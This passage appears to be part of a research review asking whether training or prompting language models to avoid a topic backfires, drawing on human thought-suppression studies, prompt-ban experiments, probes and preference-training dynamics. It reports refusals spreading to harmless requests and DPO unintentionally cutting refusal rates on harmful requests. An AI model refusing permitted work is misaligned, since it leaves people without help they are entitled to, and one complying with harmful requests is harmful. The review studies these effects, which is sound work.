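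A minute of suppression is not much practice, and the tests in these experiments usually follow almost immediately. Mamat and Anderson (2023), in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, tested more practice and a longer delay. They recruited 120 adults in 16 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic and asked them to list events they feared, hoped for or felt neutral about. For each event, participants chose a cue word and a word for a central detail.

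Over three days of online training, 61 people suppressed fears and 59 suppressed neutral events. When a cue appeared, they had to recognise the event it referred to and then block any thoughts or images of it for the rest of the four-second trial. They did this 36 times for each event. Other events, which they neither suppressed nor imagined, served as a baseline.

Immediately after training, people recalled fewer details of suppressed events than of baseline events, and the suppressed events had lost more vividness. A group average could hide a few people for whom suppression backfired, so Mamat and Anderson counted them. Only one of the 120 participants recalled more details of suppressed events after training than before. Six of the 61 who suppressed fears found those fears more vivid afterwards, but five found their baseline fears more vivid too, so suppression probably contributed little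 to the increase.

Three months later, the researchers found no delayed rebound. Among the people who had suppressed fears, 14 reported more vivid suppressed fears than before training, while 21 reported more vivid baseline fears. But the effect of suppression on recall had also disappeared, and participants recalled suppressed and baseline events about equally. Mamat and Anderson also note that memory for the suppressed events was still far below its level before training. This is weaker evidence because people forget things over three months anyway, and only the comparison with baseline events isolates the effect of suppression.

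The study supports neither the idea that repeated suppression causes problems later nor the idea that it permanently weakens a memory. Depression scores were still lower after three months, so some benefits outlasted the forgetting. An independent replication would be valuable because this is a single study and Anderson helped devise the original task.

### Which task is closer to avoidance training?

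The white bear task and the think/no-think task differ in several ways that matter for a comparison with language models.

| | White bear | Think/no-think | Avoidance training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | One effort lasting minutes | Many attempts of a few seconds | Many training examples |
| What prompts avoidance | A standing instruction | A cue | A request |
| Is the topic named? | Yes, in the instruction | Not during practice | Usually, in the request |
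| What researchers measure | Thoughts during and soon after the effort | Later recall, with the instruction lifted | Later behaviour, with no instruction needed |

Avoidance training is closer to the think/no-think task on most of these points. During training, a cue calls for a particular response on many separate occasions, and the question is what effect remains afterwards. A trained model doesn't have to keep an instruction to avoid the topic in mind while it does something unrelated, such as writing a recipe. If one had to guess from human experiments, the better guess would be that avoidance training makes the topic slightly less accessible or leaves it about the same.

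The third row is a serious problem for that guess, though. Anderson and Huddleston, whose theory Niczyporuk describes, think the white bear task makes suppression inherently difficult because it names the bear: people have to avoid the thought and also remember what they are avoiding. In the think/no-think task they see only "ordeal". But a training example in which a model refuses to explain how to build a bomb normally has the bomb in the request. The model has to process the topic in order to refuse it, as if the screen showed "ordeal–roach" every time and the student had to respond without thinking of roaches. (Niczyporuk replies that people in white bear studies usually manage to suppress the thought even though the instruction names it.)

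The guessing game is closer to the human task in this respect, because the models' training data never named the secret word. But the models had to use the word to produce good hints, while people in the human task try to keep it out of mind.

Avoidance training also generally acts on what a model writes, so it rewards a refusal whether or not the concept was active while the model wrote the refusal. The nearest human equivalent may therefore be Anderson and Green's last experiment, in which students thought of the word but withheld it, and this did not make them forget it. If that comparison is right, even the modest prediction that avoidance training reduces accessibility loses its support, although an experiment with 16 students is weak evidence for any prediction.

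False denial is another way people control what they say. *Tracing memory suppression and transformation* (Nair and Reddy, 2026) reviews experiments in which people falsely denied details of something they had seen. Afterwards they were more likely to forget having discussed those details, and in some studies they also remembered the event itself less well. Again the results vary, and according to the review, researchers have not established the cause. Denial also differs from refusal, because a model that declines to discuss bombs does not have to pretend it knows nothing about them.

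All of these comparisons are between behaviours, and nobody has shown that the behaviours share a mechanism. Niczyporuk describes the leading account of suppression-induced forgetting, in which the prefrontal cortex sends a signal that reduces activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in retrieving memories. Avoidance training changes a model's weights, which might weaken a concept, strengthen it or leave it unchanged, and we can't tell which from the human experiments.

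## Does telling a model not to mention something make it more active or more likely?

Several research groups have run versions of the white bear experiment on language models by adding a suppression instruction to the prompt. These experiments can show whether such an instruction backfires and, if it does, whether the cause is forbidding the concept or merely naming it. They leave the model's weights unchanged, so they aren't direct evidence of what avoidance training does.

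### Is the forbidden word more likely to appear?

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested one fairly small model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer. For example, one question asked for the last word of "A bird in the hand is worth two in the" ("bush"). Each question came in two versions, with and without an instruction not to use the obvious word. Rana sampled 16 answers to each question with the instruction, 40,000 in all, and counted how many used the forbidden word.

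Some words are harder to avoid than others. Rana measures this with semantic pressure, the probability that the model would give the forbidden word if nothing forbade it:

*P*₀ = Σ *P*(*s* | question without the ban).

The sum runs over the spellings *s* of the word, such as "bush" and "Bush", with or without a space in front. If a spelling takes several tokens, its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. The word also has to end after the spelling, so "bushes" does not count.

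| Probability of the word without a ban (*P*₀) | Questions | Answers that broke the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9% |

Rana fits a curve to these results:

*p*(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · *P*₀),

where σ is the same squeezing function that probes use. Suppose the model would answer "bush" with probability 0.9. The sum in brackets is then −2.95 + 2.48 = −0.47, which σ turns into 0.39, so the ban would cut the chance of "bush" from 90% to about 39%. For a word with a *P*₀ of 0.5, the formula gives 17%. These are averages, and Rana notes that single questions vary widely around the curve.

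The rate at which the model breaks the ban rises from 5% to 44% because the model was already more likely to say the words in the later rows, not because the ban backfires. Even in the last row, the ban prevents roughly half of the mentions.

At the other end of the curve, a ban may come closer to backfiring. The formula gives 5% when *P*₀ is zero, and its prediction stays above *P*₀ until *P*₀ reaches about 0.06. Taken literally, a ban makes the model more likely to say words it would hardly ever have said, which are the ones that matter for spurious mentions. However, a curve with two fitted numbers is a poor guide at its edges.

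Rana also measured the change directly, by computing each word's probability with the ban in place and comparing it with *P*₀. The ban raised the probability in 27.2% of the 624 questions where the model's most probable answer broke the ban and in 12.8% of the 1,876 where it complied, or about 16% of all questions. In the rest, the ban lowered the probability or left it the same. The 16% figure may overstate the problem because it includes increases of any size, and Rana found that processing the same prompt in a different batch typically shifts the probability by 0.003.

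When the model broke the ban on a low-pressure word, that word's probability was usually higher with the ban than without it. Rana acknowledges that this is partly circular because the questions were sorted by outcome, and a word that starts at a probability of 0.05 can hardly become the model's top answer unless something raises it. It is also unclear whether the ban caused the increase, because no version of the questions contained the word without forbidding it. Having "bush" in the prompt might make "bush" a more likely answer whatever the prompt says about it.

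In freer writing, bans appear at first sight to work perfectly. Ramnauth and Scassellati used 136 short writing tasks, such as describing an arctic environment, each paired with a concept that might come up in it. Every task came in five versions:

- the task alone;
- the task with a request to include the concept;
- the task with a ban that named the concept;
- the task with a ban that only described it, for instance as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions";
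- the task with a ban on something unrelated.

Llama-3.1-8B named the concept in 48.3% of its answers when the prompt asked for it, 12.3% when the prompt banned something unrelated, and 10.0% with no instruction. It named the concept in none of its answers under either of the two bans on it.

That zero may be an artefact, because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded answers that named the forbidden concept from their analyses of suppression. They wanted to study what happens inside a model when a ban succeeds. Their figures cover 408 answers for each of the other three versions, but only 375 and 380 for the two bans. They do not explain the difference. If all 33 answers missing for the first ban broke it, the true rate was 8%, hardly lower than with no instruction. Some or all of them could have dropped out for another reason, so the rate is between 0% and 8%.

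In the same study, Ramnauth and Scassellati also tested whether the model avoids a word but drifts towards its meaning. When the prompt told the model not to mention self-harm, for instance, it often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. They scored how close each answer was in meaning to the concept. Answers written under the ban scored only 0.012 higher than answers written with no instruction, a tenth of the increase from requesting the concept.

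Forbidding something unrelated had a larger effect than forbidding the concept itself. Average similarity was 0.275 with no instruction, 0.284 with the concept forbidden and 0.299 with something else forbidden. If a description of the Arctic moves closer to white bears when flowers are forbidden than when white bears are, the drift probably has little to do with suppressing white bears. The exclusions may account for part of the gap between the two bans, because answers that named the concept were removed when it was forbidden but kept when something else was.

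### A rebound in nine models

*Don't Think of the White Bear* makes the strongest claim that bans backfire, reporting a rebound in all but one of nine models. Each of its prompts gives a topic, forbids a related word and continues with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. One prompt asks for writing about farm animals, rules out sheep and goes on to discuss cows and pigs. The researchers then read off the probability that the model gives to the forbidden word as the next token. They define the rebound as

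Δ = log₂ *p*(word after this much text) − average log₂ *p*(word after the longest texts).

A Δ of 1 means the word is twice as probable as it is after the longest texts, and a Δ of 2 means it is four times as probable.

The baseline is the same kind of prompt, including the ban, but with more text between the ban and the point where the word's probability is measured. The researchers reason that the ban no longer has an effect by then, so the baseline gives the word's natural probability. But the ban contains the word, so the word is just as far back in the text. Models tend to reuse words that have recently appeared, so a sentence like "the farm also keeps sheep" would probably produce a positive Δ too.

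The choice of models adds to this doubt. Five of the nine, including GPT-2 Small and GPT-NeoX-20B, are base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions. Their rebound is therefore unlikely to come from a failed attempt to obey the ban, yet GPT-NeoX-20B has one of the largest rebounds. The paper also defines a suppression score for comparing prompts with and without the ban, but reports no results for it.

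The rebound depended on the type of text between the ban and the measurement. Averaged over the nine models and the range of lengths, it was 2.7 bits after text related to the topic, 2.2 after grammatical filler and 1.5 after text repeated from the prompt. This ordering is not very consistent, since related text gave the largest rebound in only five of the nine models. It also has a mundane explanation, which is that "sheep" is a natural next word after several sentences about cows and pigs.

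The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, whose average rebound never exceeded 0.15 bits. The researchers suggest this may be because its training used more synthetic data or because of its architecture, but they did not test either explanation.

In Wegner's theory, a suppressed thought breaks through when something else demands attention. *Don't Think of the White Bear* treats the intervening text as such a demand, so its abstract states that longer text intensifies the rebound. The detailed results show nearly the reverse. In the eight models with a clear rebound, the effect peaked early and fell to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of text lengths. It also had to end near zero, because it is measured against the longest texts. The abstract of the later Cognitive Science Society version keeps the claims about types of text but drops the one about length.

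### Is the concept more active?

Forbidding a concept could make it more active inside the model even if the model never writes the word. Ramnauth and Scassellati tested this with probes. In most layers, the concept was easiest to read from the activations when the prompt requested it, slightly harder when the prompt forbade it, and much harder when the prompt left it out. From layer 8 of Llama onwards, the average probe scores were 0.87 to 0.90 for requested concepts, 0.82 to 0.86 for forbidden ones and 0.14 to 0.28 for absent ones.

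In a white bear effect in the strong sense, the forbidden concept would rank above the requested one. Ramnauth and Scassellati say their results do not consistently support this, and they describe their finding as persistence under suppression.

There were exceptions in the early layers. The largest was at layer 3, when the probe read only the last token of the text and gave 0.67 for forbidden concepts, 0.37 for requested ones and 0.39 for absent ones. The prompts' wording may explain this. "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept, but "Include white bear in the description" doesn't, and an early layer has had little chance to carry information from the concept to the last token.

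They repeated the comparison in two other models, with bans that described the concept without naming it.

| Model | Concept absent | Described and forbidden | Named and requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

The ordering is the same in all three models. But a description is a weaker cue than a name, so the gap between the last two columns may have nothing to do with the prohibition.

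The high scores for forbidden concepts in the first set of probes are also weak evidence that those concepts are active while the model writes its answer. Those probes read activations at the tokens that refer to the concept. Since the analysis excluded answers that named a forbidden concept, the tokens must have come from the prompt. In effect, the probe detected "bear" where the ban contained the word "bear".

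In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) measured activity while the model wrote its answer. Lindsey told a Claude model to write out a given sentence and either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing. For each token of the sentence, Lindsey computed the cosine similarity between the activations and the direction for the word, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

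All nine of the main Claude models in the experiment, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Most of them still represented the forbidden word somewhat more strongly than a set of unrelated words. The difference in strength between the two instructions emerged in the second half of the layers and shrank towards the end.

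The final layer matters most for what a model says. In the Claude 3 models, the word's representation was still above baseline in that layer, which Lindsey compares to an impulse to say the word. In Opus 4.1, the representation had returned to baseline by that layer, so the model could represent the word in earlier layers with almost no effect on its output.

When Lindsey replaced the instructions with statements, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", the difference between the positive and negative versions became much smaller or disappeared. The models therefore seem to respond to being instructed, since a negative word near "aquariums" isn't enough to lower the concept's activity. Promising a reward for thinking about the word, or for not thinking about it, worked about as well as a direct order.

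The unrelated words in Lindsey's baseline did not appear in the prompt, so a forbidden word's remaining activity could come simply from the prompt naming it. Another researcher repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, and added a third prompt that never mentioned the word. Across 50 words and 50 sentences, telling the model to think about a word clearly raised the word's activity in the later layers. Telling it not to think about the word raised activity by at most a tenth as much, compared with not mentioning the word at all.

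The researcher tried two other measures because the result might have depended on how sensitive the first one was. One measured how strongly learned patterns in the activations responded, using only patterns selected because they react to a particular concept. They responded under "think" and almost never under "don't think". The other used a second model trained to describe activations in words, and a judge model scored from 0 to 100 how clearly each description referred to the concept. The average score was 54.4 for "think", 1.2 for "don't think" and 0.04 for no mention. The last two differ by a factor of 30, but both are very close to zero.

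In four of 2,500 cases, the sentence Gemma had to copy contained the word it had been told not to think about, and Gemma wrote around the word, which the experiment did not require. "Fresh bread was baking in the oven" became "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment". When the prompt told Gemma to think about a word, it altered the sentence in 712 of 2,500 cases, mostly by adding the word. The analysis excluded a pairing of word and sentence if Gemma altered the sentence under either instruction, which left 1,784 of the 2,500 pairings. The excluded pairings are probably those where the word was most active under "think", so the analysis may understate that effect. The comparison of "don't think" with no mention excluded the same pairings, so it could miss an increase in the word's activity under "don't think" if the increase was concentrated in them.

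### Why some bans fail

Even if bans usually reduce both the probability and the activity of a concept, they sometimes fail. The first version of Rana's paper, from January 2026, offered an explanation based on attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Their attention weights show how much each earlier token contributes. Rana reported that in 87.5% of failures, the model gave more weight to the forbidden word in the instruction than to the words "do not". On this account, the instruction primes the model with the word it forbids.

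The January version did not report how often the same pattern occurred when the ban succeeded. In the revised version, Rana reports it in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes. The pattern appears almost everywhere and is slightly more common when the model complies, so it cannot be what makes the model disobey, as Rana acknowledges in the revision. Rana found several other mistakes, including a measure of pressure that counted overlapping spellings twice, and reran all the experiments with corrected code.

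Failures and successes do differ in how much the last layers raise or lower the forbidden word's score. The feed-forward networks, which process each token separately, raise it, and the attention heads lower it. Rana measured both effects in logits, the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities. For high-pressure words, the feed-forward part of the last layer added 12.4 in failures and attention subtracted 0.8. In successes, the feed-forward part added 9.7 and attention subtracted 1.2. Without the ban, these contributions were nearly identical for the two groups of questions, so the difference arises from how the model processes the ban.

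To test whether these layers cause the outcome, Rana ran the questions with the ban but replaced one layer's activations, at the point just before the answer, with those from the same questions without the ban. When the ban had worked, this undid the suppression and raised the word's probability by up to 0.38. When the ban had failed, the replacement lowered the probability by up to 0.15. In those cases, the ban had strengthened the word's representation in the late layers.

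This is the paper's best evidence that a ban can make a word more active, but it probably exaggerates how often that happens. The test used equal numbers of failures from each of the five levels of pressure, whereas about 70% of all failures involve words from the highest level. It therefore heavily overrepresented low-pressure failures, where the word's probability must have risen for the model to fail at all. In the full set, Rana classifies 40% of failures as cases where the ban substantially reduced the word's probability, but not enough to prevent the failure. Another 33% showed little change.

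*Don't Think of the White Bear* looks for the cause of the rebound in individual attention heads. The researchers switched off each of the more than 1,000 heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct, one at a time, and measured how the probability of the forbidden word changed. About 27% of the heads contributed to the rebound, 30% worked against it and the rest made little difference. Just 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the effect. The strongest suppressing heads were mostly in layers 8 to 13, and the strongest amplifying heads were mostly in layers 12 to 17. The researchers conclude that the model begins to suppress the word and then partly undoes the suppression.

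Ramnauth and Scassellati also found attention heads in the middle layers of a closely related Llama model that respond to bans. One head in layer 14 paid considerably more attention to a concept when the prompt forbade it than when the prompt requested it, although average attention across all heads was slightly lower under the ban. The answers they analyzed had obeyed the ban, so a head can pay extra attention to a forbidden concept without the model mentioning it, and that attention might even help the model comply.

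Language models have attention heads that copy words from earlier in the text, and these would raise the probability of "sheep" after any sentence that contains it. So finding heads that amplify the forbidden word doesn't show that the ban itself backfires either. Testing whether the ban matters would require switching off the same heads while the model reads a prompt that mentions sheep without forbidding them.

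### What naming alone explains

Most of these studies lack a comparison with a prompt that contains the word without encouraging or discouraging its use. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, made such a comparison for a related problem. AI agents act by writing tool calls, which are short commands that another program carries out. When a call fails, the program usually adds the call and an error message to the prompt so that the model can try something else. Gumaan tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights, and found that this added text made them more likely to repeat the failed call. Among four possible calls, the failed call's probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards.

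To separate the effect of the call from that of the error message, Gumaan also replaced the message with a neutral acknowledgement that the program had received the call. The total change in the call's log-probability is then a sum of two parts:

total = (neutral − before) + (error − neutral).

The first part, the presence of the call in the text, accounted for 83% of the effect. The second part, the added effect of reporting the failure, was small, slightly positive for tool calls and slightly negative for program repair. So the models did take some account of error messages, at least in program repair, but the presence of the failed text outweighed the effect of those messages.

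Gumaan then added an instruction not to repeat the call. This made a repeat slightly more likely, possibly because the instruction has to quote the call again. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. All six models are tiny by current standards, and the effect of naming was weaker in the larger ones, so it may be much weaker in a leading model.

Although a failed command differs from a forbidden topic, this result agrees with the closest test in a large model. In *Verbalizable Representations*, Claude copied out a sentence, and on most tasks a forbidden concept was about as active as one that was only named. Naming could also account for the increases among Rana's low-pressure words, the rebound in the nine models, and the faint traces of forbidden words in Claude and Gemma. Rana therefore suggests bans that don't name the word, such as banning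 mentions of any cities instead of "Paris", but leaves testing them to future work.

One result is harder to attribute to the prompt merely naming what the model should avoid. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model was given an answer and wrote out reasoning that led to it. One prompt asked only for the reasoning, and another also asked the model not to reveal the answer until the end. Both prompts contained the answer, so the model was equally exposed to it.

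The researchers measured how far the answer steered the writing by comparing the model's uncertainty about each next token with and without the answer in view:

anchoring = average of [*H*(next token | question, text so far) − *H*(next token | question, answer, text so far)],

where *H* is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. On a scale calibrated with reference texts, the ban raised this from 47.5 to 52.5, and a more threatening version raised it to 52.7. Meanwhile, the overlap in wording between the reasoning and the answer fell slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2. The model mentioned the answer a little less, but its writing depended on the answer more.

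The researchers attribute this to a monitor like the one in Wegner's theory, but they did not look for one inside the model. The result may have a simpler explanation. Text that talks around an answer is easier to predict if one knows the answer, just as a riddle's clues make sense once one knows the solution. The answer's influence also did not increase on every measure. A third measure, of how much the reasoning helps to predict the answer, fell slightly under the ban, from 52.3 to 50.6.

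The task was also an unusual kind of suppression, because the model needed the answer to write the reasoning and had to state it at the end. A model writing a stew recipe doesn't need the concept of weapons. The experiment may show that it is hard for a model to hide information it is using, but it doesn't show that it is hard to avoid an irrelevant topic.

If naming a topic causes most of the apparent backfire, these results transfer poorly to avoidance training, because when a model trained to avoid weapons writes a stew recipe, nothing in the prompt mentions weapons. They are more relevant to a chatbot whose operator lists forbidden topics in the prompt of every conversation. Avoidance training would have the same effect only if it changed the weights so that the topic became active without being mentioned.

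## By what mechanism could avoidance training strengthen a topic?

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that is high when the model behaves in ways its developers don't want. How a training example changes the weights therefore depends on the loss.

### What one refusal example changes

Suppose an example pairs the request "How do I build a bomb?" with the answer "I can't help with that". Supervised fine-tuning uses the loss

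*L* = −Σ log π(next token | request, refusal so far),

where π is the probability that the model gives to the refusal's next token, and the sum runs over all the refusal's tokens. The more probable the refusal, the lower the loss. The word "bomb" occurs only in the request, which the model reads but doesn't have to predict, so nothing here rewards the model for writing "bomb".

At each position, training raises the logit of the correct token in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. It lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability. If the correct token is "can't" and the model gives it a probability of 0.10, the increase is proportional to 0.90. Once the probability reaches 0.99, the increase is proportional to only 0.01, so the example hardly changes a model that already refuses reliably.

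The same weights serve every text, so the change can spread. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split its effect on another text into factors:

change in log-probabilities ≈ −η · *A* · *K* · *G*.

*G* is the gap between the model's predictions and the correct tokens in the training example. *K* measures how much the predictions for the two texts depend on the same weights, *A* converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, and η sets the step size. If *K* is close to zero for a bomb request and a stew recipe, training on the request barely changes the model's predictions for the recipe. In a network that reads handwritten digits, training on images of 4 strongly affected predictions for images of 9, and vice versa, because the two digits look alike.

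Ren and Sutherland then fine-tuned six small language models on 5,000 examples. The preferred answer to one training question also became steadily more probable as a response to other training questions. Refusals could spread to harmless requests in the same way, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to this problem. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* provides some evidence that refusals do spread. The researchers removed the harmful wording from training requests, leaving harmless events and ordinary pleas for help. The trained models still refused some of these edited requests, but refused them less as the researchers reworded them to be less like the originals.

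The refusal spreads here, but the topic need not spread with it unless the refusal names it. Training a model to say "I can't help with building weapons" rewards it for writing "weapons". If the model began giving that answer to requests for recipes, the result would look much like the remark about the kitchen knife. But the model would only have learned to use a stock sentence too widely, which doesn't require a stronger concept of weapons.

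### A loss that rewards only the gap

Preference training adds a penalty for the worse answer. A popular method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Its loss is

*L* = −E[log σ(β log(π(*y*₊ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₊ | *x*)) − β log(π(*y*₋ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₋ | *x*)))].

- *x* is the request, *y*₊ the preferred answer and *y*₋ the rejected one.
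- π is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer.
- π₀ is the probability from a reference model, usually a copy of the model as it was before this stage. Its weights stay fixed.
- β is a positive number that controls how strongly the method holds the model to the reference.
- σ is the squeezing function from the probe formula.
- E is the average over all the pairs in the training data.

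The expression inside σ can be rearranged as

β[log(π(*y*₊ | *x*) / π(*y*₋ | *x*)) − log(π₀(*y*₊ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₋ | *x*))].

The second logarithm never changes, so the loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' current probabilities. Suppose a refusal and a harmful answer both start at 0.10, and β is 0.1. The loss is then 0.693. If training raises the refusal to 0.20 and lowers the harmful answer to 0.02, the ratio becomes 10 and the loss falls to 0.585. The loss also falls to 0.585 if the refusal drops to 0.05 and the harmful answer to 0.005, because the ratio is again 10. In that case, their combined probability has fallen by 0.145, and the loss does not depend on which other answers gain that probability.

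### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1, so lowering one word's probability has to raise others. For example, at one position a forbidden word might have a probability of 0.20, a near-synonym 0.30 and all other words combined 0.50.

| | Forbidden word | Near-synonym | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Forbidden word's logit lowered by 3, others fixed | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
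| One training step that lowers it by 3 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

In the second row, the forbidden word's share shrinks by a factor of *e*³, or about 20, to 0.01. The shares now add up to 0.81, and dividing each by 0.81 brings the total back to 1. This makes the synonym and all the other remaining words more likely by the same factor, 1.23, so the model has not moved towards the forbidden topic in particular.

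An actual training step affects the other words less evenly, because penalising one word raises the logit of every other word in proportion to its own probability. If "everything else" consists of 50 words with probability 0.01 each, a step large enough to lower the forbidden word's logit by 3 raises the synonym's by about 1.1 and each of the 50 others by about 0.04. The synonym's probability more than doubles, while the probability of each of those 50 words falls despite its higher logit.

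Ren and Sutherland use the term "squeezing effect" for the way a penalty moves probability mainly to whatever was already most likely, especially when the penalised answer was already improbable. In their DPO runs, every answer they tracked became less probable, including the preferred ones. But over eight passes through the data, the log-probability of the text formed by taking the model's most probable token at each step rose from −113 to −63.

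When a model is writing a stew recipe, the squeezing effect makes a forbidden topic less likely, because the most likely continuation is more of the recipe. The effect could strengthen a forbidden topic only where that topic was already the most likely alternative, for instance if penalising one set of bomb instructions made another set more likely. Even that is less likely than the table implies, because the table lets each logit move independently. In the experiments, rephrasings of a rejected answer lost probability faster than rephrasings of the preferred one, although neither appeared in training. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that preferred answers had a similar effect, with other answers of similar meaning also becoming more probable.

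Ren and Sutherland reduced the squeezing by fine-tuning the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers were no longer improbable. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to the ordinary model's in 69% of comparisons, and Claude preferred them in 60%. This would be a strange remedy for avoidance training, because a developer would first have to teach the model the answers it is meant to avoid.

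### When training to refuse produced fewer refusals

The loss can also fall while the preferred answer becomes less probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and consider it catastrophic when the probability shifts to answers with the opposite meaning. They first produced it in a very simple setting, training three models with up to eight billion weights on one prompt at a time. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer in a single token whether it agreed.

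When researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became much more likely. They attribute this to the direction in which DPO moves the model's final activations. A model scores each possible token by comparing these activations with a list of numbers for that token, and DPO moves the activations along the difference between the lists for "No" and "Never". The meaning the two words share largely cancels out in that difference, and what remains can point towards a word with a different or even opposite meaning.

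They then tried to make two models refuse more often, using harmful requests from a test collection. Each model wrote two answers per request, and the researchers always preferred a refusal to a non-refusal. When both answers were the same kind, a scoring model chose between them. On the training requests, DPO instead cut Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell similarly on requests held back from training.

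This is probably the clearest case of refusal training backfiring, but it doesn't show that penalising a topic strengthens it. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so DPO was penalising one way of refusing. Training only on pairs with two non-refusals also reduced refusals, which is less surprising because those pairs contain no refusal to reward. The researchers prevented the drop in refusals by keeping only the 5% of pairs whose answers differed most in the model's activations, by one measure. The rise in harmful answers also occurred on harmful requests, which already contained the topic.

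Later research found similar problems in reinforcement learning. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) studied GRPO, which scores several of a model's answers to the same prompt against one another. Penalising wrong answers often barely raised the probability of correct ones, or even lowered it. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) found that in models that use tools, the problem grows when the penalised answers are improbable or resemble correct ones, the same two conditions that the 2024 papers had identified for DPO. *SPS* (2026) argues that squeezing in reinforcement learning concentrates probability on tokens that already dominate, which makes the model's answers less varied.

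*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which covers models that handle images as well as text, attributes squeezing to poorly regulated penalties rather than to an inherent flaw in preference training. Researchers have also changed the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) gives a condition that such a loss must meet to prevent displacement, but does not prove that meeting it is enough. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that keeping the pairs that cause displacement and training on them differently works better than discarding them. Displacement and squeezing are therefore real but avoidable, and neither affects a topic specifically because it is forbidden.

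### The argument from detection

A different argument concerns the concept itself:

1. To avoid a topic, a model has to detect it.
2. Training the model to avoid the topic therefore improves its detector.
3. A better detector is active more often.
4. This activity leaks into what the model writes.

A model has to detect weapons requests if it must refuse them and answer others. It doesn't need detection to avoid a word, because it could give that word a lower logit in every context, as in the second row of the table above. Even when a model does detect requests to refuse, it may rely on familiar phrasing rather than the topic itself, as the harmless remnants of harmful requests suggest.

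Even where a model needs a detector, the base model may already have a good one, and training could just connect it to refusal. The pressure to improve the detector depends on the data. If every training example is a refusal, the model can minimise the loss by refusing everything, without a detector. If the data include harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, the model has to learn finer distinctions, which makes it more plausible that training strengthens the detector. But the gradient from each example shrinks as the model gets it right, so training does little to strengthen a detector that is already adequate.

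*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined GPT-2 after DPO made its output less toxic. DPO barely changed any part of the model, and each part had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to its earlier version. The sets of weights that promote toxic words could still produce them, so the model avoided toxic output through many small changes elsewhere. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) corrected part of this account. Weaker activation of the toxic neurons explained only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of it came from the rest of the network. Neither result suggests that DPO built up a concept of toxicity to avoid it, although toxic language is more a style than a topic.

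*The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested cultural knowledge at successive stages of training. OLMo-32B refused more sensitive questions as training went on, but the answers it did give became no less accurate. The paper concludes that training blocks the expression of knowledge without erasing it. This is only moderate evidence, because the same pattern could appear if the model had learned to refuse the questions it would have got wrong. Conversely, a model may still detect that a request is harmful while complying with it, as *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) notes.

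The third premise equates accuracy with sensitivity, but a detector can become more accurate while reacting less often. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 requests concern weapons. A mediocre detector that catches 8 of them and reacts to 50 other requests is active 58 times. A better one that catches all 10 and reacts to only 10 others is active 20 times. Training might still make the detector more sensitive, particularly if it penalises a missed weapons request more heavily than a needless refusal. A detector that catches all 10 and reacts to 100 others is active 110 times. This version of the argument is worth taking seriously, and it predicts false alarms on requests that resemble weapons requests. A stew recipe would be affected only if the detector treated kitchen knives as a cue.

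An active concept doesn't have to leak into the output. The guessing-game models kept a secret word active without outputting it. Whether a concept leaks depends on the weights between the detector and the model's choice of words. Avoidance training usually penalises paths from the detector to harmful content, but it may directly reward a path from the detector to a refusal that names the topic. An oversensitive detector and a stock refusal could then produce a spurious mention of weapons, even if the concept of weapons were no stronger than before.

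### Does a model have a monitor?

In Wegner's theory, the monitor that checks for a suppressed thought also keeps it accessible. A trained model does check for forbidden topics in a sense, since the same weights process every text. But the weights can specify what to check for without making the concept active, just as a probe's fixed list of numbers does. So a model can recognise text about weapons without keeping that concept active, even if a person has to keep a white bear in mind to recognise the thought of one.

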